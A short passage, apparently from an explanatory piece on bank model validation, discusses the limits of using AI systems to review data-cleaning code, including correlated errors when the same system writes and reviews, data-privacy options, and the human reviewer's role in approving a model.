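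An AI reviewer can also lack independence. If the developer used an AI system to write the data-cleaning code and the validator asks the same system to review it, the system may repeat its assumption about blank fields. The validator could use a different supplier's system and have it list possible faults before it reads the developer's explanation. The bank may also not be allowed to send customer records to an outside service. In that case, it could run the assistant on its own computers or give it invented records with the same columns.

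The OCC prepared its November framework for examiners with AI assistance, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text. A bank could divide the work in the same way, but approving a model takes more than editing a report. The human reviewer should rerun at least the tests that could change the decision and speak to the people who know where the data came from. An AI assistant with access only to the lender's code and training file could flag the blank employer fields as odd, but it could not learn about the short form.
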